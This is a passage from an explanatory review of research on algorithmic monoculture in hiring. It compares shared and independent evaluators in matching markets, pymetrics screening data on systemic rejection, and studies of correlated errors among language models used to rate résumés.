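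Applicants also have preferences between firms, which the theory treats as random. Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a *stable matching*, in which no applicant and firm would both rather have each other than the match they got. In such a matching, each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above some cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The firms are interchangeable, so they all have the same cutoff, set at the level that exactly fills the vacancies. An applicant with true value v gets a job if:

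- under monoculture, v + X > P_mono
- under polyculture, v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P_poly

Here the Xs are the errors and the Ps are the cutoffs. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one high score to be hired, so the cutoff must be higher to keep the number of hires the same.

Judging applicants by the best of their m scores does little to reward luck if m is large, because with so many chances to be lucky, almost everyone's best error is about equally good. Suppose errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and two applicants are worth 0.6 and 0.5. The weaker one comes out ahead about 40% of the time on a single score, but only about 3% of the time on the highest of 25 scores, because both applicants' best errors are then close to 0.5.

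Peng and Garg prove that under polyculture, where each firm uses its own evaluator, firms come closer to hiring only the best applicants as the number of firms grows. A shared score stays equally noisy however many firms use it. With enough firms, polyculture therefore leads to better hires even if the shared algorithm is much more accurate than any private evaluator.

The number of firms this takes depends on how common very large errors are. The theorem requires a distribution whose tail is lighter than exponential, such as the uniform or the normal. Normal errors require many firms, because the highest of 100 independent errors still varies about 43% as much as a single one. A hundred firms with private evaluators would therefore hire roughly as well as if they shared an algorithm with errors 43% as large, and a more accurate shared algorithm would lead to better hires.

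With Gumbel errors, independence has no benefit here, just as in the two-firm model. The highest of m Gumbel errors has the same distribution as a single one, shifted up by a constant. The cutoff rises by the same constant, so each applicant's chance of a job doesn't change.

Long-tailed errors reverse the result. In *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) show that a large polyculture with such errors hires applicants uniformly at random. An applicant's best score then depends almost entirely on whether some firm vastly overrated them, which is as likely for a weak applicant as for a strong one.

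Unlike firms in the 2021 model, the firms in these models don't choose whether to share an algorithm. Peng and Garg's theorem shows how well polyculture can perform, but it doesn't show that the outcome would be much worse if firms could choose.

### What applicants gain and lose

Under monoculture, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job has an offer from every firm and takes their first choice. Under polyculture, an applicant may have offers only from firms they like less. As in the two-firm model, the choice of system affects which applicants are left without a job but not how many.

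A strong applicant who would almost certainly find a job in a large polyculture can end up without one under monoculture because of one bad score. Some applicants are more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but less likely to get any job, so which system they should prefer depends on how much risk they can tolerate.

Peng and Garg also simulated markets in which applicants tend to prefer the same firms, so many cannot get their first choice. A shared score still gave applicants better matches on average, and separate scores still gave firms better hires.

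Polyculture also rewards people who apply widely, since each application is another chance at a lucky score. This can favour better-off applicants. In US college admissions, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Rewarding people for applying widely makes hiring worse too, because a weaker applicant who sends many applications can beat a stronger one who sends few. Under monoculture, extra applications don't improve anyone's chance of getting a job.

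Stable matching assumes that firms fill all their vacancies, but they may not if they can interview only a few people and all pick the same ones. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that firms that use the same scores fill many more jobs if they spread out their interviews. For example, a firm might interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth, but skip the second to avoid competition. To do this well, it must know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant. Working this out from its own hiring record could take hundreds of observations, so the platform would have to tell it.

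### Pooling the private evaluators

Five years after Raghavan co-wrote the paper that formalized monoculture, he and Hedden concluded that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They doubt that private evaluators are independent, and they argue that a shared algorithm could use all the information that separate evaluators have.

They tested this idea in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each score had a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

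- ordinary monoculture, in which all firms use one score
- polyculture, in which each firm uses its own score
- ensemble monoculture, in which all firms use the average of the scores from the polyculture

Firms hired the best people under ensemble monoculture for every number of firms tested. Polyculture came a close second, and ordinary monoculture was further behind. The order was the same whether firms hired in turn or made offers simultaneously. Averaging combines normally distributed errors more efficiently than taking the highest score. With 100 firms, it reduces the error to a tenth of its original size.

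The ordinary shared score in this simulation was no more accurate than each private one, so the comparison doesn't cover the case that interested Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which the shared algorithm is better. It does show that sharing a ranking doesn't have to mean giving up independent information.

Pooling may be impractical, though. One firm might give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central vendor would have to pay for both. If the private evaluators are hiring managers, the vendor would need each manager's opinion of each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of using an algorithm.

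### Too little exploration

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, in Hedden and Raghavan's view, is that it may produce too little information about overlooked candidates. If a few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a platform may treat this as evidence of low quality and stop showing it. Under polyculture, another system might still give that person a chance.

Hedden and Raghavan study this with a *bandit problem*, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards and see the reward only of the option they pick. Everyone picks whatever looks best so far. Under monoculture, they all share one record of past results, so an early run of bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better option permanently. If several groups keep separate records, as under polyculture, bad luck is less likely to mislead all of them. Hedden and Raghavan prove that with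 two options and enough time, people are more likely to fail to identify the better one under monoculture.

Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms cannot employ the same person and most must go further down the list. Even so, when Hedden and Raghavan simulated repeated hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, polyculture led to better hires than ordinary monoculture and produced better information about who the best candidates were. A monoculture that began with all the private information pooled led to much better hires than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as polyculture. Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms deliberately show some lower-ranked results to learn, and that a little randomness in people's choices can provide enough exploration.

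### Does monoculture exclude more people?

The best-known objection to monoculture, from Kathleen Creel, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors, concerns *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people get the same result from every decision-maker. They worry especially about *systemic rejection*, in which one applicant is screened out of every position they apply for. Creel argues that these applicants could reasonably object to the whole system if firms could easily adopt an alternative that would leave fewer people in their position. One such alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

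Hedden and Raghavan reply that who gets a job matters most. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 will not get one under either system. Passing an automated screen has little value to someone whom the recruiter then turns down, especially if they never learn that they passed.

They also reject the argument that monoculture must be more likely to exclude a whole social group. One algorithm is more likely to put a group at the bottom than 90 algorithms are to all do so, but people can miss out under polyculture without being at the bottom of any list. Someone whom every firm ranks second will be left without a job if each firm has a different first choice. Which system is riskier for a group depends on the biases of the available algorithms. If each algorithm put some group last, monoculture would be certain to exclude a group and polyculture might not. If none did, only polyculture could exclude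 one.

This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people out of work, provided firms still fill their vacancies. It doesn't answer the complaint that monoculture leaves out the wrong people, as Peng and Garg's model predicts. Groups can fare differently even when no single ranking is biased. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, find that if colleges' scores agree more closely for one group of students, more students in every group get their first choice, but more of that group get no place. Students in that group who score low at one college are more likely to score low at another, so applying to several colleges helps them less than it helps other students.

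### Screening data from one vendor

The most direct evidence on systemic rejection comes from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current staff from random people in pymetrics's database, then used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The researchers count applicants who weren't recommended as rejected, since employers were unlikely to consider them further.

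Only 42 models served more than one company, so most people who applied to several employers were scored by different models. But pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers.

Among people who applied to exactly four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so only about 3% of these people would have been rejected from all four if every decision had been independent and equally strict. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the models rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, from all ten. For every number of applications, the share of people rejected from every position was higher than the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for how strict each position was.

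They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But when they limited each person to positions connected to those the person had actually applied for, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

For comparison, the researchers used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The rate of rejection by every company in that experiment was close to what would be expected if companies made their decisions independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

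This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in quality. That difference alone can increase the share of people rejected by every employer. Suppose four employers decide independently, and each has a 60% chance of rejecting any applicant in the weaker half of the pool and a 24% chance of rejecting any applicant in the stronger half. The average rejection rate is 42%. If every applicant faced that rate, about 3% would be rejected by all four employers, but in this example nearly 7% are.

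Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of applicants' quality. Without data on job performance, their study cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared correct judgments or measure the welfare loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

The records also show that combining data across positions can hide harm to a group. Under a standard US guideline, a hiring process needs scrutiny if a group's selection rate is significantly lower than that of the most successful group and less than four-fifths of it. Black applicants' selection rate passed this test overall but failed it in 10.6% of positions. Without comparable data from a market with many vendors, it isn't clear whether monoculture made this better or worse.

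### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Firms that buy from different vendors may still end up close to a monoculture if the products make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often the AI systems behind chatbots do this. They looked at cases where two models both answered a question wrongly on one of two public multiple-choice leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

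Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate résumés for job openings and simulated the resulting hiring. When each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had instead picked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got none. But some of the 20% may have been poor fits for the job.

To measure how well firms hired, the researchers themselves rated some of the applicants. As the theory predicts, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and better when each picked its own. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Consistent with Peng and Garg's results, applicants in the simulation got jobs they liked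 more when all firms shared one model.

These agreement rates depend on what counts as independence. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are more tempting. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But the method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will treat the affected questions as hard. For the smaller leaderboard, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement. On the larger one, they concluded that some monoculture remained, because models clustered by developer and family.

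Why the models agree matters less to an employer than whether recruiters would make the same mistakes. If a misleading résumé fools every model but not a recruiter, replacing recruiters with models loses independent information, even if the résumé was "difficult."

The newest résumé-screening models in Kim and colleagues' work date from 2024, but studies of later models also find strong correlations. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares the hiring choices of models from ten providers and finds that 17.3% of applicants would be rejected by every model, with rates from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the overall rate was 5.6%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests models as judges of other models' answers and finds an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers,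 about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini.

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of pooling models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
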